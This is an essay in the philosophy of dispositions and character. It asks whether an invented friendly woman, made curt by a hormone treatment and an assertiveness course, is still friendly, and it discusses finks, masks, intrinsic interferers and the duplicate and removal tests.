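# Whether a character trait persists when drugs or training have changed an agent's conduct

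## The case of the friendly person who changed, and the terms needed to judge it

A character trait, such as friendliness, honesty or courage, is a relatively stable disposition of a person to act, feel and think in characteristic ways. Traits usually change slowly, as people grow older or work on themselves. A drug, a hormone or a course of training can change someone's conduct much faster, and it may be unclear whether she has lost the trait or still has it but no longer shows it. Relevant work comes from the philosophy of character, which is about people, and the philosophy of dispositions, which mostly deals with simpler cases, such as the fragility of a glass.

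Suppose that Anna has been reliably friendly for as long as anyone has known her. She greets people warmly, remembers what they told her last week and is glad to see them. Then she takes an assertiveness course and, over the same months, a hormone treatment. Afterwards she is curt. She answers a colleague's good morning with a nod, and when a neighbour asks for a favour she says no and closes the door. Is she still a friendly person? Anna is invented, and her story can go on in different ways:

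- Version 1: the change ends when the treatment stops.
- Version 2: the change is permanent.
- Version 3: only her conduct has changed. She still feels the old warmth towards the people she is curt with.

Versions 1 and 2 differ in how long the change lasts. Version 3 is about how deep it goes, and it fits with either.

The case requires that Anna's conduct has really stopped being friendly. Becoming assertive would not be enough, since many people are both assertive and warm. Course material from Nottinghamshire County Council, in England, distinguishes assertive behaviour from passive and aggressive behaviour. An assertive person takes part in groups and speaks to the point, while an aggressive one controls groups in her own interest and considers only her own feelings. If Anna had only learned to turn down favours kindly, nobody would question her friendliness.

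The usual philosophical account of a trait doesn't settle whether Anna is still friendly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* describes moral traits as fairly stable dispositions of both action and feeling, which a person can have without showing them at the moment. A generous woman is still generous on a day when she gives nothing away. A soldier who has been brave for years still counts as brave after failing in one battle, unless he goes on failing for a significant period. Anna has been curt for months, which is evidence that she has lost the trait. But the entry also holds that character usually changes through time and effort, and taking a hormone requires little of either.

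### Dispositions and occurrences

Most later writers on the contrast between dispositions and occurrences start from a chapter in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), by the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle. An occurrence is something that happens at a particular time, such as a glass shattering. A thing has a disposition if it is apt to respond in a certain way in certain conditions, and it can have one while nothing is happening. Ryle contrasts "He is a cigarette smoker", which can be true of a man who is fast asleep, with "He is smoking a cigarette now". The blog essay *The Dispositional-Occurrent Distinction* (2015) repeats this pair of examples.

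Ryle thought that many everyday words for the mind express dispositions, and that philosophers had misread them as names for hidden inner events that cause behaviour (Alvarez, 2014, *Ryle on motives and dispositions*). Some of his evidence was grammatical. For example, nobody says that a man knew the date for two minutes, took a rest and then resumed knowing it. "Anna is friendly" seems to work in the same way. It can be true while she is asleep or alone, so one curt reply does not make it false.

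Ryle went further and treated dispositions and occurrences as exclusive kinds, so that a disposition is not a happening or a state at all. The American philosopher William Alston argued against this step in *Dispositions and Occurrences* (1971). He grants that a purely dispositional *description* cannot also be purely occurrent, since philosophers define the two to exclude each other, but he denies that the same holds of the thing described. Someone's concept of an oak may cover only a large woody plant with leaves of a certain shape, but oaks also have sap. Similarly, a word may describe only what a person is apt to do, while the condition it refers to has a further nature that the word does not specify.

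Whether a disposition can be the same thing as some actual structure then depends on how one counts states. If every description with a different meaning picks out a different state, a pane's fragility and its crystal structure are two states, however closely related. Alston thought this method counted far too many states. If Schmidt happens to be exactly as intelligent as some Persian of the sixth century BC, the method counts that as a further state of Schmidt, in addition to his intelligence. It also puts the pane in a separate state for every strength and angle of blow that could shatter it. Alston proposed instead that two descriptions pick out different states only if those states differ in how they affect what the thing does or undergoes. The fragility adds no causal powers to those the crystal structure already provides, so by this criterion they are one state under two descriptions.

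He also argued that a disposition can be an occurrence in the modest sense of being brief. Keeping one's mind on a tennis stroke, for example, might consist entirely in being ready to respond, and it lasts only a moment.

Both points matter for Anna. If Alston is right, "Anna's friendliness" may refer to a standing condition of her brain, and whether that condition is still there is a separate question from how she now behaves. (He didn't claim that every disposition must rest on some underlying structure. A particle without parts might simply react as it does, but people do have such structure.) And in version 1 her curtness can be a real disposition even though it lasts only as long as the prescription. Alston claimed only that his way of counting was a reasonable choice, and he pointed out that nobody knew which brain states were in question. His account leaves room for a fact about Anna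 beneath her conduct but gives no way to find it.

### Stimulus, manifestation, basis and tracks

A disposition has a stimulus, the condition that triggers it, and a manifestation, the response in which it shows. With a fragile glass, a knock is the stimulus and breaking is the manifestation. The causal basis is the underlying feature that gives the thing the disposition. For the glass, this is something about the arrangement of its atoms.

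Even for fragility, the stimulus and manifestation are hard to specify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) asks whether splintering or the collapse of a house of cards counts as a manifestation of fragility, and whether twisting a thing is a stimulus in the way that striking it is. Philosophers therefore often use a two-step approach that the American philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1997. They first translate a one-word term such as "fragile" into a phrase that states the stimulus and manifestation ("disposed to break when struck"), then ask what it takes for the phrase to be true of something.

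The translation is harder for "friendly", because friendliness is a multi-track disposition. *The Dispositional-Occurrent Distinction* summarises the philosopher Jennifer McKitrick's account, in which a single-track disposition has one kind of trigger and one kind of manifestation, while a multi-track disposition has several of each. Friendliness can be triggered by a greeting, a colleague's bad news or a stranger looking lost. It shows in acts (stopping to help), in feelings (being pleased to see someone) and in thoughts (noticing that a guest has nobody to talk to). In version 3, Anna's feelings still respond as they used to, but her acts do not. Whether she is still friendly depends partly on how much of the trait lies in the acts, and the word "friendly" has no fixed weighting of acts, feelings and thoughts.

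### The simple conditional analysis

The most natural way to say what a disposition amounts to is with an "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Ryle and the American philosophers Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine as explicit supporters of what philosophers now call the simple conditional analysis:

*x is disposed to M in C if and only if x would M if C occurred.*

Here C is the stimulus and M is the manifestation. The glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it.

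This would settle Anna's case quickly. Let C be a greeting and M a warm reply. If someone greeted Anna now, she would not reply warmly, so she is not disposed to. Versions 1 and 2 get the same verdict, because all that counts is what she would do at the time in question, not whether the treatment will wear off. In version 3, the verdict differs by track. She is still disposed to *feel* warmly when greeted, but no longer to *act* warmly.

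The analysis fails for glasses, because the "if" sentence is false of some things that have the disposition and true of some things that lack it.

A fink is something that removes a disposition as soon as its stimulus occurs, before the disposition can manifest. *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* (Handfield and Bird, 2007) retells the best-known example, which comes from Lewis. In it, the fink is a sorcerer who wants to protect a fragile glass. He does nothing to the glass until someone strikes it, then casts a spell that makes it non-fragile before the blow can break it. Until he casts the spell, the glass has the same make-up as any other fragile glass, yet it would not break if someone struck it.

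Finks are less exotic than this makes them sound. The philosopher C. B. Martin, who devised the earliest such counterexamples in 1957, imagined a live wire joined to a device that makes the wire dead whenever a conductor touches it. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* reports George Molnar's remark that such devices are commonly bought and are called fuses. A fink can also give an object a disposition it lacked before the test. *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* describes a tough plastic cup that the sorcerer would make breakable at the moment of a blow. The cup would break if struck, although it is plainly not fragile now.

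A mask, or antidote, leaves a disposition intact but blocks its effect. The standard example is a fragile glass in thick packing material. The glass survives being dropped, but the packing hasn't changed the glass, and someone presumably packed it because it was fragile. Handfield and Bird illustrate the difference between a mask and a fink with a hearth fire that could burn the house down if it got too hot. A sprinkler that douses the fire when the heat rises is a fink, because the fire loses its power to destroy the house. Steel plates that drop around the fireplace are a mask, because the fire behind them keeps all its power. They admit that some cases blur the line. Firefighters who soak a building, for example, make it less flammable and also interfere with the burning.

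Mimics show the response without having the disposition. Handfield and Bird give the example of an iron cooking pot attached to a grenade that any knock would set off. The pot would break if someone struck it, but nobody would call it fragile. Similarly, a receptionist who is charming on the telephone only because her manager is listening would pass a test of conduct for friendliness without being friendly. Warm conduct is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the trait.

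### Attempts to repair the analysis

Adding "other things being equal" or "in normal conditions" to the analysis doesn't help much, for two reasons given in the earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. First, packing a valuable glass is normal. Second, unless someone can say which conditions are normal, the amended analysis may amount only to the claim that a dropped vase would shatter unless it didn't.

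A minority of philosophers, among them Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen, defend the simple analysis by denying the verdicts. On their view, the packed glass is *not* disposed to break when struck. It is disposed to break when struck in the absence of packing, and the "if" sentence matching that disposition is true. The drawback is that a glass would lose a disposition when someone wraps it and regain it when they unwrap it. Lewis objected to a version of this defence because he thought that dispositions were intrinsic, meaning that they depend on what the thing itself is like and not on its surroundings. If so, a wire attached to one of Martin's devices ought to have the same dispositions as a perfect duplicate with no device attached.

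Lewis's own amendment adds the disposition's causal basis to the analysis. On his account, x is disposed to M in C if and only if x has some intrinsic property B such that, if C occurred and x kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause x to M. This handles finks, because the sorcerer's glass has a structure that would lead to breaking if it lasted. It handles masks less well, since the packed glass keeps its structure and still doesn't break. For masks, Lewis resorted to including the absence of packing in the stimulus, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, fits poorly with his insistence that surroundings don't matter.

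David Manley and Ryan Wasserman start instead from the fact that dispositions come in degrees. One glass can be more fragile than another, and one person can be friendlier. They propose that x is disposed to M in C when x would M in a suitable proportion of the fully specified situations in which C holds. Context helps determine what proportion is suitable. This is closer to how people talk about character, but Anna's case remains difficult because the answer now depends on which situations count. She may be friendly if they include ones in which she never took the hormone, but not if they include only those in which the hormone is at work.

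### Interference from inside

A case similar to Anna's appears in *Character and Consistency*, by the philosopher John Doris. He imagines being friendly but so shy that every occasion for friendliness also triggers the shyness, which always keeps the friendliness from showing. He counts this as masking, and notes that people do excuse the awkward by saying that they are nice underneath. He then sets aside the metaphysics and asks what evidence would justify calling someone friendly. He answers with a looser version of the "if" sentence, which says that a person with a trait will show it, in conditions that call for it, with a probability markedly above chance. If someone repeatedly fails to show friendliness in those conditions, the burden of proof falls on whoever still wants to call her friendly.

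By that standard, those who say Anna is still friendly must explain her changed conduct. Unlike the defenders of a permanently tongue-tied man, they can point to years of friendly conduct. Doris holds that such a record is the strongest evidence where it departs from what nearly everyone would do, so Anna's patience with rude callers would count for more than her good cheer at parties. But the record is evidence of what she was like before the course and the treatment, and it cannot by itself show that the trait survived either of them.

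The standard examples don't settle this either. The sorcerer stands apart from the glass, the packing is wrapped around it, and the grenade is not part of the pot. Handfield and Bird observe that finks and masks are typically features of a thing's situation, so one can distinguish the thing's own causal basis from whatever interferes with it. That distinction is much harder to draw for Anna, because the hormone acts within her body and what she learned on the course is now a habit. Philosophers disagree about whether anything inside an object can mask one of that object's dispositions. Anna's friendliness may still be there, held back by something that now belongs to her, or that something may be part of what makes her no longer a friendly person.

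## The view that the friendliness is gone

Sungho Choi, Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird hold that a feature inside a thing cannot mask or fink its dispositions, at least if the feature is there to stay. Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, puts the position in general terms. If something appears to have a disposition, but also has an inner feature that would stop the disposition from showing whenever its stimulus occurred, we should say that it lacks the disposition, not that the feature blocks it. On this view, Anna is not friendly while the hormone and the habits from the course keep her curt.

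Everyday talk about changes of temper fits this view well. Lewis remarks in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that dispositions come and go, and that people can cause these changes. Glass-blowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile. Annoyances can make a man irascible, and peace and quiet can soothe him again. Nobody says that the soothed man is still irascible and the quiet is suppressing it. But these are easy cases, since annealing alters the structure that made the joint fragile. It is harder to say whether a disposition is gone when the old structure stays and something else is added to it.

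### The enchanted glass, the uranium and the milk

Handfield and Bird start from Lewis's sorcerer, who stands ready to make a fragile glass tough as soon as someone strikes it. In their version, the sorcerer enchants the glass in advance, giving it a property of its own that would make it lose its brittle structure when struck, so he no longer needs to intervene. The glass still has the molecular structure of any other fragile glass, but they find it plausible that it is not fragile. It has lost the basis of its fragility because of what the sorcerer added, even though he took nothing away.

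Anna's friendliness could be gone in the same way even if everything that once made her warm is still in her brain. She might not have to learn friendliness again to regain it, just as the glass would be fragile at once if the sorcerer lifted the enchantment.

The uranium example began as a case of interference from outside. In Bird's version of 1998, which Schrenk (2010) discusses in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, boron rods drop into a pile of uranium when its radioactivity rises. They absorb the radiation and stop the chain reaction. The pile's own structure does not change, so it remains disposed to react. Handfield and Bird ask what happens when one draws the boundary of the object in different places:

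- The uranium alone is disposed to melt down.
- The uranium together with the raised rods is also disposed to melt down, but a fail-safe mechanism outside it would lower the rods first. Its disposition is finkish.
- The uranium, the rods and the fail-safe mechanism together are not disposed to melt down, provided that the mechanism works.

We therefore have to say which object the question is about. Turyn's *On dispositional masks* makes the same point about packing: bubble wrap masks the fragility of a glass, but the glass and wrap together form a larger object that is not disposed to break when dropped. When people ask whether Anna is friendly, they mean the whole woman, with her altered body and new habits, so she resembles the uranium with its safety equipment built in. Someone might reply that a part of her still resembles the bare uranium, but nobody has ever met Anna without her habits,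 whereas an engineer can remove the uranium from its safety equipment and study it.

In the last example, Joon is lactose intolerant. Milk makes him uncomfortable because his body does not produce lactase, the enzyme that breaks lactose down. Sometimes he mixes lactase into a milky drink and feels fine afterwards. He is still lactose intolerant, and the added enzyme acts as an antidote. Another man, Jim, drinks milk without trouble because his body makes lactase. The enzyme does the same work in Jim's gut, yet no one would call him a lactose-intolerant man with a built-in antidote. Handfield and Bird explain the difference by saying that lactase production is intrinsic to Jim, while Joon's supply comes from outside him.

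This is the most persuasive of the three examples, because it involves no magic and the verdict on Jim is hard to dispute. If an inner blocker left a disposition in place, everyone who digests milk would be lactose intolerant. Choi argues similarly that aluminium would then be disposed to rust and healthy birds disposed to fall. The same argument applies to character. Suppose that Anna, in her friendly years, often felt a flash of irritation that her good nature always suppressed. If inner blocking leaves a disposition in place, she was an unfriendly person all along but never showed it.

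Those who feel that something friendly remains in Anna may be thinking of a capacity. Handfield and Bird note that we claim less when we say someone has a capacity than when we say they have a disposition. A person who never smokes is capable of smoking but not disposed to smoke. Anna may likewise still be capable of warmth, and might show it if her neighbour's house burned down, but that capacity alone does not make her a friendly person.

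### Choi's duplicate test

Choi has proposed two questions that he thinks guide people when they decide whether a thing x has a disposition D. Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, sets them out as follows:

- Conditional test: if x underwent the characteristic stimulus of D, would it show the characteristic manifestation?
- Duplicate test: could there be a duplicate of x, under the same laws of nature, that clearly has D?

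A duplicate shares all of a thing's intrinsic properties, but its surroundings may differ. The packed glass fails the conditional test because it would survive a drop, but it passes the duplicate test because an exact copy without packing would be fragile. The glass with a sorcerer standing by passes the duplicate test for the same reason. The enchanted glass fails both tests, since every exact copy is enchanted too.

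A copy of Anna in another town, among patient colleagues and likeable neighbours, would have the same body chemistry and the same habit of saying no. When someone wished her good morning, she would nod and walk on. No copy of Anna is clearly friendly. If Anna had turned curt only because her new manager punished small talk, a copy in a kinder office would have been as warm as ever. The test therefore separates a change in the person from a change in her circumstances, which is much of what people want to know when an old friend turns cold.

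In version 3, the copy is still glad to see people but doesn't show it, so the duplicate test, like the simple conditional analysis, gives different results for feeling and acting.

Real changes of character are also rarely complete. Anna might still return one greeting in three as warmly as before. According to Turyn, Choi treats some apparent cases of inner interference as dispositions that show only with a certain probability, like a coin's disposition to land heads. On that approach, Anna would have a weaker disposition to friendliness, and we wouldn't need to suppose that a full-strength one was being masked.

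Handfield also proposes a reason why inner interferers should matter so much. He suggests that to call a glass fragile is roughly to say that its *overall* intrinsic state would, in ideal conditions, cause it to break if something struck it. Conditions are ideal when no fink or antidote is at work outside the glass and the actual laws of nature hold. Anything new inside the glass changes its overall state, and if the new state would not cause it to break when struck, the glass is no longer fragile.

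Shape works differently, because it depends only on an object's geometry. Choi imagines a triangular object made of a strange substance that makes the object rectangular as soon as anyone counts its corners. A count would never give three, but the object is triangular now, even though the substance that would change its shape is inside it.

This suggests a way to resist the verdict on Anna, because on Alston's account "Anna's friendliness" may refer to a particular condition of her brain, which could survive the hormone much as the triangle survives its tricky substance. Handfield would presumably reply that this condition is only something that *used to* make her friendly. His examples don't prove that reply. He describes his claim as a conceptual one about when people apply dispositional words, and says that intuitions about a few concrete cases support it. The duplicate test is similarly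 limited, since it shows only that no copy of Anna is *clearly* friendly. Someone who thinks that Anna is friendly underneath will think the same of her copies and grant only that it isn't obvious.

### The privileging problem

Handfield and Bird have a further argument, addressed to those who think that a disposition and its inner blocker can coexist, which comes from a dispute about what it is to follow a rule. C. B. Martin and John Heil proposed that someone who means addition by "plus" has a disposition to give correct sums, and that something blocks this disposition when she gets one wrong. This explanation works well if a loud noise caused her mistake. But Handfield and Bird describe a man called Saul who makes mistakes without any external cause. In one case, he has perfect silence, pencils, paper and a sensible amount of coffee, and still forgets to carry a digit.

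Suppose that Saul adds 189 and 277 and answers 456 instead of 466, because he has a poor memory and forgets to carry the 1. Martin and Heil would say that he was disposed to answer 466 and that his memory interfered. But given the memory he has, he was also disposed to answer 456. Lewis was willing to accept this sort of result, and thought that a glass with an inner fink might be both disposed to break when struck and disposed not to. If following a rule just means being disposed to answer in line with it, Saul follows both addition and a deviant rule on which 189 plus 277 is 456. Anyone who holds this view of rule-following has to explain why addition is *his* rule and the other is merely a by-product of his bad memory. Handfield and Bird call this the privileging problem.

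Whatever made Anna warm is still in her, and would produce a warm reply if nothing interfered. Left to themselves, the hormone's effects would produce a nod, and so would the habit of refusing that she practised on the course. If each of these gives her a disposition, she is disposed to be both friendly and curt, and calling friendliness her real disposition ranks one inner feature above the others. It is not obvious what would justify that ranking. The fact that her friendliness came first does not, since a man who was timid as a boy but has been confident for forty years is no longer timid. The ranking could instead depend on which feature is strongest, or on which one Anna is glad to have, but these may be different features.

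Choi, Handfield and Bird avoid the difficulty by asking what everything inside Anna together disposes her to do, so they do not need to give any feature a special status. This is an advantage, but they settle the matter by refusing to separate Anna's character from anything else in her that affects her conduct.

### Looking for the friendliness in a part of the brain

One could reply that neuroscience might provide the ranking. Perhaps one part of Anna's brain produces her warmth, and the hormone acts elsewhere. That part would then keep its disposition, and the hormone would be outside that part, as the packing is outside the glass.

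Handfield and Bird consider the same idea using the example of a pocket calculator. The calculator has a ten-digit display and an equally small memory, so it can't add very large numbers. Its processor can add any numbers it receives, so one would only need to upgrade the display and memory to extend the calculator's range. One might conclude that the addition rule is in the processor. If Saul's brain is built like this, his grasp of addition might be in one component and the source of his lapses in another.

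They raise several objections to this. Whichever part one chooses, some interference will be inside it. For example, every piece of Saul's brain will decay within two hundred years, so no part of it could finish a sum that takes longer. The problem is more immediate for Anna. The hormone may act on the same cells that used to produce her warmth, and then no boundary separates the friendliness from the interference.

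A part of a brain also doesn't do what a person does. Without memory, all that remains of Saul's adding may be a step that repeatedly adds two single digits and perhaps a carried 1, which hardly looks like a disposition to add long numbers. Greeting a neighbour takes more than a warm impulse, since Anna has to recognise him, remember that his wife has been ill, judge whether he wants to talk and find something to say. Without those abilities, the remaining part of her brain might be disposed only to send a certain signal when a familiar face appears, which isn't friendliness.

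The choice of part also needs a justification. The calculator's dispositions depend on whether we pick out the processor alone or the processor together with the memory. Likewise, a neuroscientist could pick out only the circuit that once produced Anna's warmth, in which case she counts as friendly, or include the tissue that now responds to the hormone, in which case she counts as curt. A brain scan doesn't show which of these is Anna's character, so the privileging problem now applies to her parts instead of her dispositions.

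Handfield and Bird think it plausible that future neuropsychologists will be able to answer questions of this kind, and they mention evolutionary accounts of what a part of the body is for as one possible route. But they complain that the defenders of inner masks had not started on the problem.

### Is the hormone part of Anna?

So far the argument has assumed that whatever makes Anna curt is a feature of hers. Handfield and Bird say that being inside something is not enough to make a thing an intrinsic feature of it. A man sitting in his office is not an intrinsic feature of the office. A lead pellet that someone has swallowed isn't an intrinsic feature of him either, since an exact copy of him could lack one. They suggest that milk may also remain foreign to the drinker while it lines his stomach, and may become intrinsic to him as he digests it.

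A hormone tablet in Anna's stomach is like the pellet. A hormone circulating in her blood is harder to classify. If it has changed how her cells respond, that change is a feature of Anna, however we classify the hormone itself. The habits from the assertiveness course are the clearest case, because they involve no foreign substance. Even a philosopher who treats the hormone as outside interference must accept that the course changed Anna herself.

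Whether something is an intrinsic feature of Anna depends on what she is like now, not on where it came from, since two exact copies can have different histories. If the hormones her own glands make belong to her, it is difficult to exclude identical molecules from a pharmacy. So the contrast between Joon and Jim can't rest on Joon's lactase coming from outside his body. Most plausibly, it rests on the fact that Jim's body goes on producing the enzyme and Joon's does not. By that standard, Anna resembles Jim in version 2, where the change is permanent and needs no further doses, and her friendliness is gone. In version 1, where her curtness lasts only as long as the treatment, she is closer to Joon, who remains lactose intolerant however often he takes his enzyme. The parallel with Joon isn't exact, though, because lactase works on the milk and leaves Joon as he was, whereas the hormone works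 on Anna.

Alcohol raises the same doubt about version 1. Turyn regards intoxication as a likely inner interferer, because it is an intrinsic state that interferes with some of a person's capacities. If Saul is too drunk to add, the strict form of the view implies that he has lost the disposition to follow the rule for addition and regains it as he sobers up, which is hard to believe. Handfield and Bird are willing to grant the philosopher Michael Fara's exception for relatively temporary interferers. With that exception, their case against Anna's friendliness is much stronger in version 2 than in version 1.

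One of Handfield's own examples involves a hormone, but it shows little about whether Anna has changed. A soldier without armour is vulnerable. He takes a powerful growth hormone that would heal any wound before it could endanger his life, and Handfield thinks it obviously correct to say that he is no longer vulnerable. Handfield uses the example to extend the argument to dispositions that depend partly on a thing's surroundings, which the duplicate test does not cover. But protection from outside removes vulnerability just as well. As McKitrick observes in *The metaphysics of dispositions* (1999), a vulnerable thing ceases to be vulnerable when someone builds a fortress around it, even if the thing itself hasn't changed. The soldier's case therefore can't show that interference from within has a special power to remove dispositions. Friendliness also doesn't depend on surroundings in this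 way, since a friendly woman is still friendly when she is alone in a prison cell.

### When something outside disables the inner interferer

Clarke, in *Intrinsic finks* (2008), argues that Choi's two tests contradict each other when something outside a thing has disabled its inner fink. The enchanted glass can illustrate this if there is a second sorcerer beside it who does not alter the glass but whose presence would stop the enchantment from working. If someone struck the glass now, it would break, so it passes the conditional test. Yet every exact copy still carries the enchantment, and by the reasoning Choi's supporters use, no copy is clearly fragile. Similarly, Anna might have a friend who follows her everywhere and would neutralise the hormone the moment anyone greeted her. She would then reply warmly, but no copy of her would be clearly friendly.

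Handfield's account of ideal conditions suggests that the glass isn't fragile. The account excludes outside interference, and the second sorcerer is outside the glass. Without him, the glass would not break. Similarly, a tough plastic cup isn't fragile merely because a sorcerer would make it breakable at the moment of a blow. By the same reasoning, Anna is not friendly, because her friendly behavior depends on her attentive friend.

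That seems right about her, but it relies on a prior view of whether she is friendly underneath. Handfield concedes that we have little grasp of what finks and antidotes are, except as things that make the "if" sentence false. So whether the second sorcerer interferes with the glass or removes an interference depends on whether the glass was fragile to begin with. Someone who already thinks Anna is friendly underneath will say that her friend removes a mask, and the duplicate test cannot show that this is wrong.

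## The view that the friendliness remains but is blocked from within

Randolph Clarke, Lauren Ashwell, Anthony Everett, Matthew Tugby and other philosophers think that something inside a thing can block one of its dispositions without removing it. If they are right, the hormone and the course may have left Anna's friendliness in place and only stopped it from showing.

Clarke argues from examples, and Kittle retells two of them in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*. In one, a strong man acquires an inner property that removes his strength whenever he touches a heavy object. He will never lift anything heavy again, but until he touches the object, his muscles are like those of any other strong man, and Clarke counts him as strong. The property is an intrinsic fink because it removes his strength just when he would use it. The other example is of an intrinsic mask. When Clarke was eight or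 nine, he broke clear of the defenders in a game of American football and ran for the goal, but he dropped the ball on the way. He thinks that he himself had both the power to carry the ball all the way and a tendency to drop it while running, and that on that run the tendency masked the power.

Tugby (2016), in *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions*, reports Choi's reconstruction of why people accept that a thing can keep a disposition that something inside it blocks. First, the thing has a part that we would normally take to give it the disposition, such as a man's muscles. Second, an inner blocker plays the same causal role as an outer one, so it seems arbitrary to say that only the inner one removes the disposition.

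Both observations apply to Anna. Her brain may still contain whatever made her warm. A manager who punished small talk could make her just as curt as the hormone does, but nobody would say he had taken her friendliness away. Choi, Handfield and Bird explain the difference by saying that a person's dispositions depend on everything inside her, and the manager isn't inside her. Those who believe in inner masks need an argument against that explanation as well as examples.

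Ashwell (2010), in *Superficial Dispositionalism*, argues that anyone who accepts finks and masks should accept inner ones. One of her examples is a berry with poisonous flesh and an indigestible skin. Someone who swallows it whole comes to no harm, because the poison never gets out. Ashwell still counts the berry as poisonous, and thinks removing the skin would only reveal a disposition it already had. A critic could reply that the flesh is poisonous but the whole berry is not, just as uranium on its own is disposed to melt down but uranium with built-in safety equipment is not. It would be strange to tell a child that the berries aren't poisonous, but perhaps only because the child might chew them and release the poison.

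She also argues that her opponents' position conflicts with their own assumption that ordinary dispositions such as fragility are intrinsic. For example, if the enchanted glass becomes fragile when a second sorcerer nearby disables the enchantment, its fragility depends on who is nearby. To keep fragility intrinsic, her opponents have to accept, as Handfield's account implies, that the glass still isn't fragile.

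### A robot with a safety device

Tugby's own argument starts from the question of whether an imaginary robot called Batfink is disposed to electrocute people. While its battery is connected, Batfink's body carries enough charge to kill any living thing that touches it. But a charge modulator disconnects the battery at the moment of contact, so people can touch the robot safely.

Ashwell gives one reason to think a disposition can remain while being blocked from within. If Batfink had no such disposition, the modulator would have nothing to guard against, yet Batfink plainly needs the modulator. Similarly, in version 1 of Anna's story, she has to keep taking the hormone to stay curt. If her friendliness has already gone, it isn't obvious what the later doses are doing.

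Tugby thinks opponents can reply that the modulator is necessary because Batfink would *become* disposed to electrocute people without it. Similarly, they can say that the later doses stop Anna from becoming friendly again. But if a new disposition appears when someone removes the modulator, something must account for it. Tugby stipulates that the modulator detaches easily and that removing it changes nothing else in the robot, including the battery, the wiring and the charge. Opponents would therefore have to explain what Batfink has gained that could make it deadly.

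Tugby considers two candidates. The first is the property of lacking a modulator. Following David Armstrong and George Molnar, he argues that an absence can't give a thing a disposition, because only what is present in the thing can have effects. (He thinks everyday explanations that cite absences, such as that a plant died because nobody watered it, are loose talk.) The second is a new total structure, consisting of the remaining parts and nothing more. His reply to this is aimed at philosophers like Handfield, who tie a thing's dispositions to its overall inner state. The remaining parts were there before, so only the absence of anything more is new, and an absence can't give a thing a disposition. Tugby concludes that Batfink was disposed to electrocute people all along.

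One could resist this conclusion by saying that "disposed to electrocute" perhaps just describes how the whole robot would behave, and becomes true when a part is removed. Similarly, a bag of marbles becomes a bag of only red marbles when someone takes out the single blue one, and no marble has to change or be added. Tugby would reject the comparison, since he takes dispositions to be real features of things, grounded in properties that have effects, whereas Handfield's claim is about the use of words. So the argument from Batfink is strong if "Anna is friendly" refers to a condition in her that produces warm behaviour, as Alston's account allows, and much weaker if it sums up how she would behave.

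### The removal test

Tugby turns the case into a general test. A thing has a disposition that something inside it blocks if it meets two conditions:

- It has a part that we would ordinarily think gives it the disposition.
- Someone could physically remove the alleged blocker without making any other positive change to the thing.

Batfink meets both conditions. Its battery is the kind of part that makes things dangerous to touch, and the modulator can be removed without adding a new part.

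The test is meant to answer an objection from Choi, who argues that Clarke's reasoning leads to absurd results. Aluminium has the kind of microstructure that makes other metals rust, but it doesn't rust because its surface reacts with oxygen to form a dense oxide skin that protects the metal underneath. If the strong man is still strong because he keeps his muscles, then aluminium is disposed to rust and its oxide skin masks the disposition. Likewise, a bird is heavy enough to fall, so a healthy bird in flight would be disposed to fall, and its ability to fly would mask this. Clarke replies that an inner feature sometimes blocks a disposition and sometimes removes it, so the cases need not all be treated the same way. Choi answers that Clarke must give a principled way to distinguish blocking from removal.

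Tugby agrees with Choi about aluminium and uses the second condition to explain why. Any aluminium exposed to oxygen forms the protective skin, because doing so is part of what aluminium is. Removing this behaviour would require turning the metal into something else, such as an alloy, which has new positive properties. Aluminium is therefore more like the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's example of a knife-shaped piece of butter, which would cut wood if it turned to steel. The butter could gain the power to cut wood, but it has no such power now for anything to mask.

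Tugby accepts the result that Choi finds absurd, that a flying bird is disposed to fall, because the bird has to work constantly to stay up. He makes a similar reply to Handfield and Bird about lactose: people who digest milk may be disposed to suffer from it, with their own lactase as the mask. He adds that the lactase is outside the milk, so Handfield and Bird should treat it as an ordinary external mask on the milk's disposition to harm the drinker. They would then have to say that the milk is disposed to poison the drinker, but that the drinker is not disposed to be poisoned by it. This reply is weaker than the one about aluminium, since most people would deny that a glass of milk is disposed to poison a healthy adult.

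The first condition matters in the case of a brick. One can think of a rectangular brick as a ball with extra material around it, which a chisel could remove without adding anything. This raises the question of whether the brick is disposed to roll downhill but its corners mask the disposition. Michael Fara answered that the corners are permanent, and that only temporary features can mask. Choi replied with a brick that keeps changing between a rectangular and a round shape. Its corners are temporary, but it still isn't disposed to roll while it has them. Tugby answers that a solid brick has no spherical part in any ordinary sense. A garden wall has brick-shaped parts, but it doesn't have star-shaped or dog-shaped ones just because someone could carve them out.

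Tugby claims only that his two conditions are jointly *sufficient*, so something that fails one of them might still have a blocked disposition. Yet he treats aluminium's failure to meet them as grounds for agreeing that it isn't disposed to rust. If one accepts Tugby's argument, meeting both conditions would be good evidence that Anna's friendliness has survived, but failing one would leave the question open.

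### Circumstances and thresholds

Kittle answers Choi without relying on removal. He thinks that a phrase such as "disposed to break when dropped" doesn't pick out one disposition, because it leaves out the circumstances. He imagines a metallurgist called Ally, who tests metal rods at between 10 and 20 kelvin, close to absolute zero. Some of them shatter when she drops them, and she classes these as disposed to break when dropped. In her kitchen, she would class the same rods as not disposed to break when dropped. She is using the same words for two dispositions, one defined by extreme cold and the other by the temperature of a London house, so she hasn't changed her mind and the rods haven't lost a disposition.

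The bird seems less puzzling once the circumstances are specified. It would fall in a vacuum, where its wings have nothing to push against, and probably at a height of 10 to 20 kilometres. It is therefore disposed to fall in those circumstances and to fly in ordinary air. It would be absurd to claim that it is disposed to fall in the same circumstances in which it flies.

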